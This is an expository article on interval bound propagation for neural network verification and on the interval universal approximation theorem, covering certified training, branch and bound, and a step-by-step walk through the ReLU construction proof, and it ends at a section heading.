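# Interval universal approximation: what interval bound propagation can and cannot certify about neural networks

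## How does interval bound propagation certify a network, and why can it fail?

Interval bound propagation (IBP), also known as interval analysis, bounds the outputs of a neural network over a whole region of inputs at once. It replaces every number in the network's computation with an interval, carries the lower and upper bounds through each operation in turn, and returns an interval that is certain to contain every output the network can produce on that region. Numerical analysts used interval arithmetic to track rounding and measurement errors long before it was applied to neural networks. In machine learning, IBP is mainly used to prove that small changes to an input, such as an image, cannot change the class that a network assigns to it.

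The bounds are quick to compute but often loose, and much of the theory concerns how loose they have to be. The central positive result, the interval universal approximation theorem, shows that networks with tight bounds exist. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved the first version in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*.

### Networks, perturbations and robustness

A feed-forward neural network is a function built from layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds constants, and applies a nonlinear function, called the activation, to each result. A common activation is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), R(x) = max(0, x). A classifier has one output per class, called a logit, and assigns the input to the class with the largest logit.

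An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change to an input that makes the network misclassify it. Its size here is the l-infinity distance, the largest change to any single coordinate. The l-infinity ball of radius ε around an input x₀ contains every point whose coordinates all lie within ε of those of x₀. This ball is a box, meaning a product of intervals, one per input coordinate. Here each interval has length 2ε. For a colour image with values scaled from 0 to 1, ε = 8/255 lets every colour value move by up to eight of its 255 steps. The classification of x₀ is robust at radius ε if the network assigns the same class to every point in the ball.

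Attacking the network cannot establish this, because an attack can miss a misclassification that exists. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a small network and a handwritten eight. A standard gradient-based attack with 200 steps and 10 random restarts found no misclassification within ε = 0.1, but an exhaustive search found a perturbation of that size that makes the network classify the image as a two.

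### The interval rules

Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, describe a network as a combination of constants, inputs, sums, multiples by a constant, and activations. A constant c becomes the interval [c, c], and each input starts as its own side of the box. The remaining operations need one rule each:

- Addition: [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d].
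- Multiplication by a constant λ: λ·[a, b] = [λa, λb] if λ ≥ 0, and [λb, λa] if λ < 0.
- A monotone (never decreasing) activation t: t([a, b]) = [t(a), t(b)].

The last rule applies to both the ReLU and the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a smooth S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the rules on a network with a single neuron, N(x₁, x₂) = σ(x₁ + 0.5·x₂), and the box B = [0, 1] × [0.6, 1]. Multiplying the second interval by 0.5 gives [0.3, 0.5], and adding the first gives [0.3, 1.5]. The sigmoid σ is monotone, so the interval output, written N#(B), is [σ(0.3), σ(1.5)], or roughly [0.574, 0.818]. If the boundary between two classes is at 0.5, this proves that the network assigns every point in B to the upper class, because the whole interval lies above 0.5.

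Real implementations process one layer at a time. For the linear part of a layer, Wx + b, Gowal and colleagues store each interval as a centre μ and a radius r. The new centre is Wμ + b and the new radius is |W|r, where |W| is the matrix of absolute values. This requires two matrix products, so the whole analysis takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

With several classes, the last step compares the bounds on their logits. If the lower bound for class y exceeds the upper bound for every other class, the network predicts y everywhere in the box. An input that passes this test is certified, or provably robust, at that radius. The test reduces a claim about infinitely many images to a few inequalities. *TorchLean* (2026), a formalisation of neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, includes it as a theorem.

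### Soundness, and what a failed proof means

Interval bound propagation is sound, meaning that the true range of the network on a box B, the interval from its smallest to its largest value there, always lies inside N#(B). This holds because each rule returns an interval that contains every result its operation can produce from operands in the given intervals. The inputs lie in their sides of the box, so the results of the first operation lie in the first computed interval, and the same argument applies to each later operation up to the output.

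The converse fails because N#(B) may contain values that the network never takes. Suppose that safety requires an output of at least 0 and IBP returns [−0.2, 3]. The network may drop below zero somewhere in the box, or −0.2 may be an artefact of the interval arithmetic. Since the interval is the same in both cases, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) call such bounds inconclusive in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*. IBP can refute a property only when the entire interval violates it, which would mean that every point of the box does too. This cannot happen in a robustness query, where the network classifies the centre of the box correctly, so if IBP fails to prove robustness, the result is always inconclusive.

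*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) gives an example of the second kind. Its small ReLU network assigns classes by the sign of the output and is robust on the input intervals [−3, −1], [−1, 1] and [1, 3]. IBP returns [−1, 1] for all three, so it cannot determine the sign on any of them.

### Where the precision goes

Baader and colleagues give a simple example of this loss of precision. The function x − x is always 0 on [0, 1], but the interval rules give [0, 1] + [−1, 0] = [−1, 1].

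The addition rule treats its two operands as if they could vary independently, so it bounds x − x′ for two unrelated numbers x and x′ in [0, 1]. This is the dependency problem of interval arithmetic. In the definitions of Mirman and colleagues, the problem arises at the step that copies a value, taking x to the pair (x, x). This step turns an interval into a full square, although the pairs that can occur form only the square's diagonal.

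If each input appears just once in a continuous formula, the problem does not arise and the interval output is the true range. The sigmoid example was exact for this reason. The sum x₁ + 0.5·x₂ does reach 0.3, at the corner (0, 0.6), and 1.5, at (1, 1). Networks with hidden layers seldom have this form, because every input feeds many neurons and later layers combine those neurons' outputs.

This can happen when the logits are compared. Suppose two logits are z₁ = h + 1 and z₂ = h, where the hidden value h lies in [0, 2]. Their intervals, [1, 3] and [0, 2], overlap, so the test fails even though z₁ is always larger by exactly 1. Gowal and colleagues avoid this loss by merging the comparison into the final linear layer. They bound the difference z₁ − z₂ as a single linear function of the last hidden values, so in this example h cancels before any interval arithmetic. The method can't be extended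 back through a ReLU, because terms don't generally cancel through a nonlinear function.

### Equal functions with different bounds

So the loss belongs to the way one writes a function down, and not only to the function. Compare two small ReLU networks:

- 1 − R(x) + R(x − 1)
- R(1 − R(x))

Both equal 1 for x ≤ 0, 1 − x for 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, and 0 for x ≥ 1. On the box [0, 2], the true range of both is [0, 1].

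IBP gives different bounds for the two formulas. In the sum, R(x) has the interval [0, 2], so 1 − R(x) has [−1, 1]. The term R(x − 1) has [0, 1], so the total is [−1, 2], three times as wide as the true range. In the nested formula, 1 − R(x) again has the interval [−1, 1], but the outer ReLU cuts off the negative part and gives [0, 1], which is exact. The sum's bound is loose because the sum stays at zero beyond x = 1 only when two growing terms cancel, and interval arithmetic misses this by bounding each term separately. The nested formula avoids the problem because it doesn't rely on cancellation.

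The bounds depend on the input box too. On [0, 1] the sum also returns exactly [0, 1], because R(x − 1) is zero throughout. Baader and colleagues give two ReLU networks for the same function. On the box [0, 1], the first returns [0, 3/2] and the second returns [0, 1]. Interval bound propagation can therefore prove that the output stays within 1/4 of [0, 1] for the second network but not for the first.

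It is easy to loosen a network's interval bounds without changing the function it computes. Adding the terms c·x − c·x, for example, widens the output interval on [0, 1] by c at each end, and c can be as large as one likes. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) observes more generally that any network can be rewritten so that this kind of analysis loses precision. Rewriting a network with loose bounds to make them tight is much harder.

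### Incomplete and complete verification

Boetius and colleagues call a verifier sound if it produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, and complete if it produces one or the other for every network in finite time. IBP is sound but incomplete. Splitting the box into pieces can compensate for this, because IBP never gives a wider interval on a piece than on the whole box, and on a single point it returns the network's exact value. Branch and bound uses this approach. It computes bounds, splits the box wherever they are inconclusive, and repeats.

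We can prove that the earlier sum 1 − R(x) + R(x − 1) never falls below −3/4 on [0, 2] by splitting the interval. IBP gives a lower bound of −1 on the full interval, which is inconclusive. On [0, 1] the lower bound is 0, which is sufficient, but on [1, 2] it is still −1. Halving [1, 2] gives a lower bound of −1/2 on both [1, 1.5] and [1.5, 2], which completes the proof after five runs of IBP.

Boetius and colleagues cite interval arithmetic with repeated halving as an example of a complete verifier. Strictly speaking, the method needs the property to hold with some slack. The same network never falls below 0, but the halving would go on forever without proving it, because on any piece [a, b] to the right of 1 the lower bound is a − b, which is negative however short the piece is.

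The larger obstacle is the number of pieces. Halving every side of a box with m inputs produces 2ᵐ of them, and a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. Modern verifiers therefore tend to split on neurons instead. They pick an unstable ReLU, one whose input interval contains 0 in its interior, and treat its active and inactive cases separately, usually with tighter relaxations than intervals. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound, came first in the field's 2026 annual competition, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

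Even so, the number of cases can grow very quickly. Exact robustness verification is NP-hard, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network. The competition sets a time limit for each query, 100 seconds in its CIFAR-100 image benchmark, so even a complete verifier can run out of time before it reaches an answer. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a timeout scores zero, the same as "unknown".

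### IBP as a verifier and as a training objective

Branch and bound leaves the network unchanged but requires extra computing time for each input. Certified training instead adjusts the network's weights to improve the bounds. Gradient descent can do this because the interval rules are differentiable almost everywhere.

Gowal and colleagues do this by computing worst-case logits for each training image, using the lower bound for the true class and the upper bound for every other class. Their loss is κ times the ordinary classification loss plus 1 − κ times the same loss on the worst-case logits. Training starts as ordinary training, with κ = 1 and ε = 0, then gradually lowers κ and raises ε. IBP can run at every training step because it requires only about two passes through the network, whereas a complete verifier that may need minutes for one image would be too slow. According to *Improving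 Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), IBP is at the core of all recent state-of-the-art methods of certified training.

A training objective does not have to be sound, because it is not used to prove anything. One leading method, SABR, propagates only a smaller box inside the ball, so the resulting bounds are not guaranteed to hold for the rest of the ball. The proofs are produced after training, often with another tool. Gowal and colleagues evaluate their networks with an exact solver, which they allow ten minutes per image. If it runs out of time, they fall back on a relaxation, and they count any image that remains unsettled as attackable. Kaulen and colleagues also define certified accuracy by complete verification. The certified accuracy reported for an IBP-trained network may therefore rest on proofs from a method other than IBP.

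Training of this kind can succeed only if some network both approximates the target function and has tight interval bounds. For the descending ramp above, a tight formula was easy to write by hand. But nobody can write down a formula that separates cats from dogs in thousands of dimensions, and it is not obvious that any network close to such a function has tight interval bounds on every box. In 2019, when certified accuracy was far behind ordinary accuracy, Baader and colleagues asked whether certified training can ever succeed or whether there is a fundamental limit.

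## What does the interval universal approximation theorem claim?

The interval universal approximation theorem guarantees that, for every continuous function on a closed and bounded domain, there is a neural network that is close to the function and whose interval bounds are close to the function's true range on every box in the domain. This removes one possible limit on certified training. Baader and colleagues proved the theorem for ReLU networks. Wang, Albarghouthi and Jha (2020), in *Abstract Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extended it to most other activations in common use. Both results strengthen a much older theorem about networks' values at single points.

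### The classical theorem

The classical universal approximation theorem dates from 1989. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, studied networks with one hidden layer, which compute sums of the form

G(x) = α₁σ(w₁·x + θ₁) + … + αₖσ(wₖ·x + θₖ).

Here σ is any continuous function that tends to 0 at minus infinity and to 1 at plus infinity. Cybenko proved that for every continuous function f on the unit cube and every δ > 0, there is a sum G of this form such that |G(x) − f(x)| < δ for every x in the cube. The theorem places no limit on the number of neurons k or the size of the weights.

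His proof is by contradiction. If these sums could not approximate every continuous function, then by standard results in functional analysis there would be a non-zero weighting of the cube's points, with positive or negative weights, under which every function σ(w·x + θ) integrates to zero. Making w very large turns σ(w·x + θ) into a step function, so the weighting would have to give every half-space a total weight of zero. Fourier analysis then shows that the weighting is zero everywhere, which is a contradiction. The proof shows that a network exists but does not give its weights.

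Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, independently proved a version for any closed and bounded set. Their activation must never decrease, but it may jump. One of their examples is the ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1. Two ReLUs produce this ramp as R(x) − R(x − 1), so the theorem also covers ReLU networks. According to Wang and colleagues, Leshno and colleagues showed in 1993 that the theorem holds if and only if the activation is not a polynomial. Polynomials fail because one hidden layer with an activation of degree d can only compute polynomials of degree at most d.

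### Why close values are not enough

If a network N is within δ of f at every point, then on any box the minimum and maximum of N are within δ of those of f. A verifier that computed N's exact range would therefore return nearly the right bounds for f, which is why Baader and colleagues remark that the classical theorem is sufficient for anyone who uses a complete verifier.

Closeness at points gives no such control over the interval output N#(B), as the two formulas for the descending ramp showed.

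With one hidden layer and a monotone activation, loose bounds can be unavoidable. The tent function on [0, 2], which rises linearly from 0 to 1 at x = 1 and falls linearly back to 0 at x = 2, is an example. Let N be a one-hidden-layer network within 0.1 of it on this interval. Each term of N either never falls or never rises as x increases. N must climb by at least 0.8 between 0 and 1, so its rising terms together climb by at least that much. N must also drop by at least 0.8 between 1 and 2, so its falling terms together drop by at least that much. Interval arithmetic adds up the full change of every term over [0, 2], so the output interval is at least 1.6 wide, although the tent function's range has width 1. This holds however many neurons the layer has, so tight bounds for this function need more than one hidden layer.

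### The statement

Let C be a compact set, meaning a closed and bounded one, of points with m real coordinates, and let f be a continuous real-valued function on C. For every δ > 0 there is a neural network N such that, for every box B contained in C,

[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ N#(B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ],

where l is the minimum of f on B and u is its maximum.

Wang and colleagues call such a network a δ-interval approximation of f. In Baader and colleagues' version of the theorem, N is a ReLU network. Wang and colleagues' version holds for any squashable activation (roughly, one that can be used to build a function that levels off at two different heights), with N using only that activation.

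For example, if f(x) = x on [0, 1] and δ = 0.1, the theorem guarantees that the interval output for the box [0.2, 0.7] contains [0.3, 0.6] and lies inside [0.1, 0.8].

### One network for every box

Most of the theorem's difficulty comes from the order of its quantifiers. The network N is chosen after the function and the tolerance but before the boxes. The same N therefore has to work for every box in the domain, including tiny boxes and long thin ones, whichever inputs or perturbation radius someone later checks.

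For a single box known in advance, the classical theorem would almost be enough. It gives a network that approximates f on that box, and two more ReLUs can clip the network's output to [l, u]. Interval arithmetic handles clipping exactly, so the interval output stays within [l, u], however loose the bounds were before the clip.

This trick fails when the bounds must also be tight on a second box. The tent function equals R(1 − R(x − 1) − R(1 − x)) on [0, 2]. Over that interval, both inner ReLUs have bounds [0, 1], the expression inside the outer ReLU has bounds [−1, 1], and the output has bounds [0, 1], which are exact. On the smaller box [0.5, 1.5], interval propagation again gives [0, 1], but the tent never falls below 0.5 there. The lower bound is off by 0.5, so this network is not a δ-interval approximation of the tent for any δ below 0.5, even though it computes the function exactly.

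The box must lie inside the domain, which is a mild restriction for images because their pixel values range over the unit cube. A perturbation ball around an image with a black pixel extends below zero, but the valid images in it still form a box. Baader and colleagues also point out that boxes can cover balls in other norms. A verifier can then run IBP on each box separately, and the theorem applies to all of them because N does not depend on the box.

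### The two inclusions

The right inclusion, N#(B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ], limits how loose the bounds can be, which makes proofs possible. For example, if f is at least 0.7 throughout a box and δ = 0.1, then IBP will prove that N is at least 0.6 there.

The tolerance δ is absolute, so it does not shrink with the box. For f(x) = x and δ = 0.1, the true range on [0.50, 0.51] has width 0.01, while the theorem permits any interval output inside [0.40, 0.61], which is 21 times as wide. Sharper bounds on small boxes require a smaller δ, and therefore a different network.

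The left inclusion, [l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ N#(B), keeps the interval output from being too narrow. When u − l is less than 2δ, the lower endpoint l + δ is greater than the upper endpoint u − δ, so [l + δ, u − δ] counts as the empty set and the inclusion holds trivially. On the box [0.45, 0.55] in the same example, l + δ is 0.55 and u − δ is 0.45, so only the right inclusion imposes a condition.

The theorem is no weaker when the left interval is empty, because the left inclusion follows from the right one and the soundness of IBP. Applied to single points, the right inclusion places N within δ of f. At a point of B where f reaches its minimum l, the network's value is therefore at most l + δ. Since IBP is sound, the lower end of N#(B) is at most that value. The same argument at the maximum shows that the upper end is at least u − δ. Both ends of the interval output are therefore within δ of the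 ends of the true range on every box.

A single point x is a box whose sides have length zero. For such a box, l = u = f(x), and the interval output is the number N(x). The theorem then reduces to |N(x) − f(x)| ≤ δ, which is the classical approximation property. Unlike the classical theorem, it does not guarantee that one hidden layer is enough.

### The bounds describe the network

N#(B) need not contain every value of f on the box, because it bounds N, which only approximates f. Baader and colleagues give the example f(x) = −x³ + 3x on [−2, 2], with a large tolerance of δ = 8/5. On the box [−1, 1], the true range is [−2, 2], and their network's interval output is [−2, 6/5]. This output misses the values of f above 6/5 but still satisfies the theorem, because 6/5 is within 8/5 of the true maximum, 2.

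An interval proof about N is therefore not yet a proof about f, but widening the interval output by δ at each end gives an interval that always covers the true range of f. In this example, the widened interval is [−18/5, 14/5]. The distinction matters little for a deployed classifier, because the network itself makes the predictions, but it matters if f is a specification, such as a control law, that the network is supposed to replace.

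### Several outputs

A classifier with many classes needs a function with many outputs. Both teams extend the theorem one coordinate at a time. They build a separate network for each coordinate of f and place the networks side by side. If lᵢ and uᵢ are the minimum and maximum of the i-th coordinate on B, then the i-th interval of the output satisfies

[lᵢ + δ, uᵢ − δ] ⊆ N#(B)ᵢ ⊆ [lᵢ − δ, uᵢ + δ].

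The result is an almost optimal box around the set of output vectors, but it can still describe that set poorly. For example, the function f(x) = (x, x) maps [0, 1] to the diagonal of a square, and the best box around the diagonal is the whole square. Likewise, even exact bounds on each of the earlier logits, h + 1 and h, cannot separate them. For more than two classes, one has to choose the target function with this in mind.

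### From ReLU to other activations

Baader, Mirman and Vechev published their theorem at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2020. They describe it as the first proof that accurate, interval-certified networks exist.

Some earlier existence results used the Lipschitz constant, a cap on how fast a function can change, to certify networks. If a network's cap is known, a region around each input can be certified, and its size depends on how far the top class's score exceeds the others. Baader and colleagues cite two such results from 2019, by Anil and colleagues and by Cohen and colleagues, and note that both cover only Lipschitz functions. The interval theorem covers every continuous function, including √x on [0, 1], which is not Lipschitz because its slope is unbounded near zero.

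Wang, Albarghouthi and Jha posted their generalisation later in 2020, when they called the permitted activations "limit-bounded". The word "abstract" in the paper's title refers to abstract interpretation, a method of analysing programs by running them on simply described sets of inputs instead of single inputs. Boxes are among the simplest such sets.

The final version appeared at the programming-languages conference POPL in January 2022 under a new title, *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, with Gautam Prakriya as a fourth author. Wang and colleagues now stated the theorem for "squashable" activations and added a proof that constructing the approximating networks is computationally hard in general.

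### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows only that a suitable network exists, so it gives no information about the bounds of any particular trained network and no way to tighten them.

The tolerance δ can be arbitrarily small but must be positive. The theorem does not provide a network whose interval output equals the true range on every box, or a single network that works for every tolerance.

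The theorem also gives no bound on the number of neurons. Neither does the classical theorem of Hornik and colleagues. Baader and colleagues leave the size of the network to future work, along with the difficulty of finding it by standard optimisation. Their constructive proof shows how to build N from f, but it is not a training method, because it requires knowing where f is high and low across the whole domain. In image classification, f is known only through labelled examples.

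### Too little capacity, or a failed optimiser

Baader and colleagues nevertheless draw a practical conclusion. Suppose someone has trained a network n′ and is satisfied with its accuracy. Since n′ is a continuous function, the theorem applies with f = n′. So, up to the tolerance δ, there is a second network n that is as accurate as n′ and that interval analysis can certify as well as a complete verifier can certify n′. If training fails to find n, they write, either n "did not possess the required capacity or the optimizer was unsuccessful".

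Hornik and colleagues had drawn a similar conclusion from the classical theorem. They attributed any failure in applications to inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or the lack of a deterministic relation between input and target. The last cause does not apply to the interval version, because the target n′ is a function.

Networks trained for certified robustness were much less accurate than ordinary networks, and this gap needed explaining. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, the best certified accuracy that Baader and colleagues cited at radius 8/255 was 32.04%. That network classified 49.49% of unperturbed images correctly, while networks trained without regard to robustness exceeded 95%.

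The claim is logically hard to dispute, because for a given architecture, either some choice of weights yields a suitable network and training failed to find it, or no choice does and the architecture is inadequate. But the claim gives no reason to think that either problem can be fixed. The network might need far more capacity than any computer could provide, and finding the weights might be intractable for every algorithm, in which case blaming the optimiser explains very little.

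The theorem's guarantee also depends on how robust n′ is. If n′ clearly changes its prediction under a small perturbation, a network that follows it closely will do the same, and no bounds can certify it there. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 95% accuracy is therefore not evidence that 95% certified accuracy is achievable. That would require a function that is both that accurate and robust, and the theorem assumes such a function is given.

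## How is an interval-approximating network built from ReLUs?

Baader and colleagues prove the theorem by constructing the network explicitly. Given a continuous function f on a closed box and a tolerance δ, they divide f into thin horizontal slices, build a ReLU network for each slice, and add the results. The proof extends to other compact domains because the Tietze extension theorem lets one extend f continuously to a surrounding box. A network that meets the tolerance on every box in the larger domain also meets it on the boxes in the original one.

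### Why a grid is not enough

A grid of bumps is enough to approximate f at single points. Each bump is centered on a grid point and has the height of f there, and the approximation is the sum of the bumps. Only the few nearest bumps are non-zero at any one point, so the sum stays close to f.

When a box spans many grid cells, the interval bounds of all the bumps it touches add up. For example, the constant function f = 1 on [0, 1] is the sum of 11 tents centred at 0, 0.1, …, 1, each with height 1 and falling to 0 at the neighbouring points. On the box [0, 1], each tent takes every value from 0 to 1, so interval addition gives [0, 11], even if the bounds on each tent are exact. A finer grid makes the bounds looser, and a spacing of 0.01 gives [0, 101].

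Clipping the sum at 1 would correct the upper bound but leave the lower bound at 0, because every tent is zero somewhere in the box. This is the dependency problem again. The tents peak at different points, but interval addition treats them as if they could all peak or all vanish at once. Wang and colleagues credit Baader and colleagues with the idea of avoiding this problem by slicing the function's values as well as gridding its domain.

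### Slicing the function

Let ξ₀ be the minimum of f over the whole domain. Above it, mark the levels ξ₁, ξ₂ and so on at a spacing of δ/2, up to the maximum of f. If the levels do not fit exactly, a slightly smaller δ makes them fit. Slice k is the part of f that lies between two neighbouring levels:

- fₖ(x) = 0 where f(x) ≤ ξₖ
- fₖ(x) = f(x) − ξₖ where ξₖ < f(x) < ξₖ₊₁
- fₖ(x) = δ/2 where f(x) ≥ ξₖ₊₁

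The sum of ξ₀ and all the slices equals f. If f(x) lies between ξₖ and ξₖ₊₁, the slices below slice k are full and bring the sum up to ξₖ, slice k adds the remaining f(x) − ξₖ, and the slices above it are zero.

Unlike the tents, the slices all rise and fall together with f. On any box, every slice reaches its minimum where f does and its maximum where f does. If the exact range of each slice were known, interval addition would then give the exact range of f for any number of slices.

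A ReLU network can only approximate a slice. The network Nₖ for slice k has an interval output inside [0, 1] on every box, and the complete network is

N(x) = ξ₀ + (δ/2)·(N₀(x) + N₁(x) + …).

After the multiplication by δ/2, the bounds on each slice lie in [0, δ/2], so an imprecise slice widens the output interval by at most δ/2, the slice's height. The remaining step is to ensure that only a few slices are imprecise on any one box.

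### Choosing the grid

The construction still needs a grid on the domain. Since f is continuous on a compact set, it is uniformly continuous by the Heine–Cantor theorem. There is therefore a whole number M such that f changes by at most δ/2 between any two points that differ by at most 1/M in every coordinate. The grid consists of the points whose coordinates are multiples of 1/M.

A steeper f needs a finer grid. For f(x) = x and δ = 0.1, a spacing of 1/20 is enough. The function √x is infinitely steep at zero and rises by 0.05 between 0 and 0.0025, so the same δ requires a spacing of 1/400.

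A grid box is any box whose corners are grid points, so it can span many cells. Large grid boxes get their own bumps. In the constant-function example, the whole interval [0, 1] is a grid box, and a bump that equals 1 throughout it gives the lower bound of 1 that the small tents could not.

### Building a bump

For a grid box with sides [a₁, b₁], …, [aₘ, bₘ], the bump should equal 1 inside the box and 0 from one grid step outside it, and its interval bounds should show this. Each coordinate gets two ramps:

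1 − R(Mℓ(aᵢ − xᵢ)) and 1 − R(Mℓ(xᵢ − bᵢ)).

The first ramp equals 1 to the right of aᵢ. To the left of aᵢ, it falls with slope Mℓ, where ℓ sets the steepness, and continues below zero. The second ramp is its mirror image at bᵢ. Interval analysis is exact on each ramp because xᵢ appears only once in its formula.

A point lies in the grid box when all 2m ramps equal 1, so the bump takes the smallest of them and applies a final ReLU to remove negative values. The minimum of two numbers is half of x + y − |x − y|, which four ReLUs can compute:

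min(x, y) = ½·[R(x + y) − R(−x − y) − R(x − y) − R(y − x)].

This formula loses precision. Suppose x and y both have the interval [0, 1], so their minimum does too. Then R(x + y) has the interval [0, 2], R(−x − y) has [0, 0], and R(x − y) and R(y − x) both have [0, 1]. The formula therefore gives ½·[−2, 2] = [−1, 1]. The lower end is too low because it combines x + y = 0 with x − y and y − x both equal to 1, although those two differences can never be positive together.

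A shorter formula, min(x, y) = x − R(x − y), also gives [−1, 1]. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, proved that no finite ReLU network computes the maximum of two numbers with exact bounds on every box, even under the triangle relaxation, which encloses the graph of each ReLU in a triangle and is tighter than IBP. The same must hold for the minimum, since min(x, y) = −max(−x, −y), so the bump has to work with an imprecise minimum.

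The size of the loss is known. Let x have the interval [a, b] and y the interval [c, d]. If [a, b] lies entirely below [c, d], the true range of the minimum is [a, b], but the formula returns

[a − (d − c)/2, b + (d − c)/2],

which is too wide at each end by half the width of the interval that should not matter. If the two intervals overlap, it returns

[a + c − (b + d)/2, (b + d)/2].

### How steep ramps absorb the loss

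If an input box B lies inside the grid box, every ramp has the interval [1, 1] on B. The minimum is exact on single values, so the bump also returns [1, 1].

Now let B lie wholly beyond the neighbouring grid points. Disjoint boxes are separated along at least one coordinate, so at least one ramp is low on all of B. Let b be its upper bound there. The other ramps may have wide intervals reaching up to 1. The true minimum never exceeds b, but by the formulas above, a single ReLU minimum can return an upper bound as high as (1 + b)/2.

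With gentle ramps, this would make the bump's upper bound too loose. For example, if the grid box is the unit square, the grid spacing is 1 and ℓ = 1, then each ramp reaches 0 exactly one step away. The thin box {−1} × [−5, 5] passes one step to the left of the square, where the bump is 0. The low ramp has the interval [0, 0], but the two ramps for the second coordinate have a joint upper bound of 1, so the final minimum gets an upper bound of 1/2. If many bumps in a sum had bounds this loose, their errors would add up as they did for the tents.

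Baader and colleagues prevent this by choosing ℓ = 2^(⌈log₂ 2m⌉ + 1), where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The network takes the minimum of the 2m ramps in pairs, over ⌈log₂ 2m⌉ rounds, and each round can at worst halve the distance between the low ramp's upper bound and 1. One grid step outside the grid box, the low ramp is at 1 − ℓ or lower, so these halvings cannot bring its upper bound above zero. In the plane, for example, there are four ramps and ℓ = 8, so the low ramp is at −7. Two rounds of minima can raise its upper bound to −3 and then to −1. The final ReLU turns the result into [0, 0]. The ramps have to continue below zero because the first halving could raise the upper bound of a ramp that stopped at 0 to 1/2.

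The lower bound on the minimum can be much worse. If four ramps each have the interval [0, 1], the lower bound is −3, but this does no harm because the final ReLU raises it to 0.

On a box that straddles the edge of the grid box, the bump's interval bounds may be loose, but they stay inside [0, 1]. The lower bound can't be negative because the final ReLU removes negative values, and the upper bound can't exceed 1 because the bump takes the minimum of ramps that are at most 1. The bump is an indicator network whose interval bounds are exact wherever the rest of the proof relies on them. Wang and colleagues later replaced it with a simpler network that doesn't need a minimum.

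### One network per slice

The network for slice k, Nₖ, should be 1 where f is clearly above the slice and 0 where f is clearly below it. Baader and colleagues consider every box on which f is at least ξₖ₊₂, one full slice height above the top of slice k. For each such box, they take the smallest grid box that contains it. This gives a finite list, even though they consider infinitely many boxes, because there are only finitely many grid boxes. Nₖ is the sum of the bumps of the grid boxes in the list, clipped at 1 by the function 1 − R(1 − z).

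This network has two properties on every input box B:

- If f ≥ ξₖ₊₂ on B, then Nₖ#(B) = [1, 1].
- If f ≤ ξₖ₋₁ on B, then Nₖ#(B) = [0, 0].

For the first property, B lies inside one of the listed grid boxes, and that box's bump returns [1, 1]. The other bumps may overlap B and have loose bounds, but their lower ends are at least 0. The sum therefore has a lower end of at least 1, and the clip reduces the interval to [1, 1]. The list includes grid boxes of every size so that a single bump can cover B.

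The second property relies on the choice of grid. A listed grid box extends less than one grid step beyond a box on which f ≥ ξₖ₊₂. Since f changes by at most δ/2 over one step, f is at least ξₖ₊₁ throughout the grid box. Each bump falls to zero within one further step, and f is still at least ξₖ over that distance. A box on which f never exceeds ξₖ₋₁ therefore doesn't overlap the region where any bump is nonzero, so every bump returns [0, 0] on it, and so does their sum.

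On all other boxes, the proof uses only that Nₖ#(B) lies inside [0, 1].

### Counting the imprecise slices

Fix an input box B, and let l and u be the minimum and maximum of f on it. Choose p and s so that l lies between ξₚ and ξₚ₊₁, and u between ξₛ and ξₛ₊₁. If l and u are at least a few levels apart, the slices fall into five groups:

- Slices up to p − 2 lie well below the true range, and their networks return [1, 1].
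- Slices p − 1, p and p + 1 are close to l, and their networks return some interval inside [0, 1].
- Slices p + 2 to s − 2 lie between l and u, and their networks return exactly [0, 1].
- Slices s − 1, s and s + 1 are close to u, and their networks again return some interval inside [0, 1].
- Slices from s + 2 upwards lie well above the true range, and their networks return [0, 0].

The third group may contain thousands of slices with the widest possible interval, [0, 1], but this loses no precision. Each slice ranges from 0 to 1 on B, so [0, 1] is the exact interval for it. The networks for these slices are all 0 at the point of B where f equals l and all 1 at the point where f equals u, so adding their intervals loses no precision either.

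That leaves at most six slices whose bounds the proof does not determine, three at each end, or fewer on a small box where the two groups overlap. Baader and colleagues speak of four slices in their overview, two for each bound, which are the ones that can widen the output interval. In the worst case at the lower end, the networks for slices p − 1 and p have a lower bound of 0 although f is above ξₚ. A lower bound of 0 for slice p + 1 is correct, because l does not reach that slice. Similarly, only slices s and s + 1 can make the upper bound too high.

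The theorem now follows by counting. For the lower end of N#(B), the p − 1 slices in the first group contribute δ/2 each, and the others contribute at least 0:

lower end ≥ ξ₀ + (p − 1)·δ/2 = ξₚ₋₁ = ξₚ₊₁ − δ ≥ l − δ.

For the upper end, only slices 0 to s + 1 can contribute anything, and each contributes at most δ/2:

upper end ≤ ξ₀ + (s + 2)·δ/2 = ξₛ₊₂ = ξₛ + δ ≤ u + δ.

If l or u is too close to the minimum or maximum of f over the whole domain for some of these slices to exist, the same bounds still hold, with slack. Together, the bounds give the right-hand inclusion, N#(B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ].

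The left inclusion needs no separate count, because it follows from the right one and the soundness of IBP.

The argument works for a box B of any size, shape or position. Only the choice of p and s depends on B, and these numbers are not used to construct the network, so a single network can satisfy the theorem on every box.

### The cubic example

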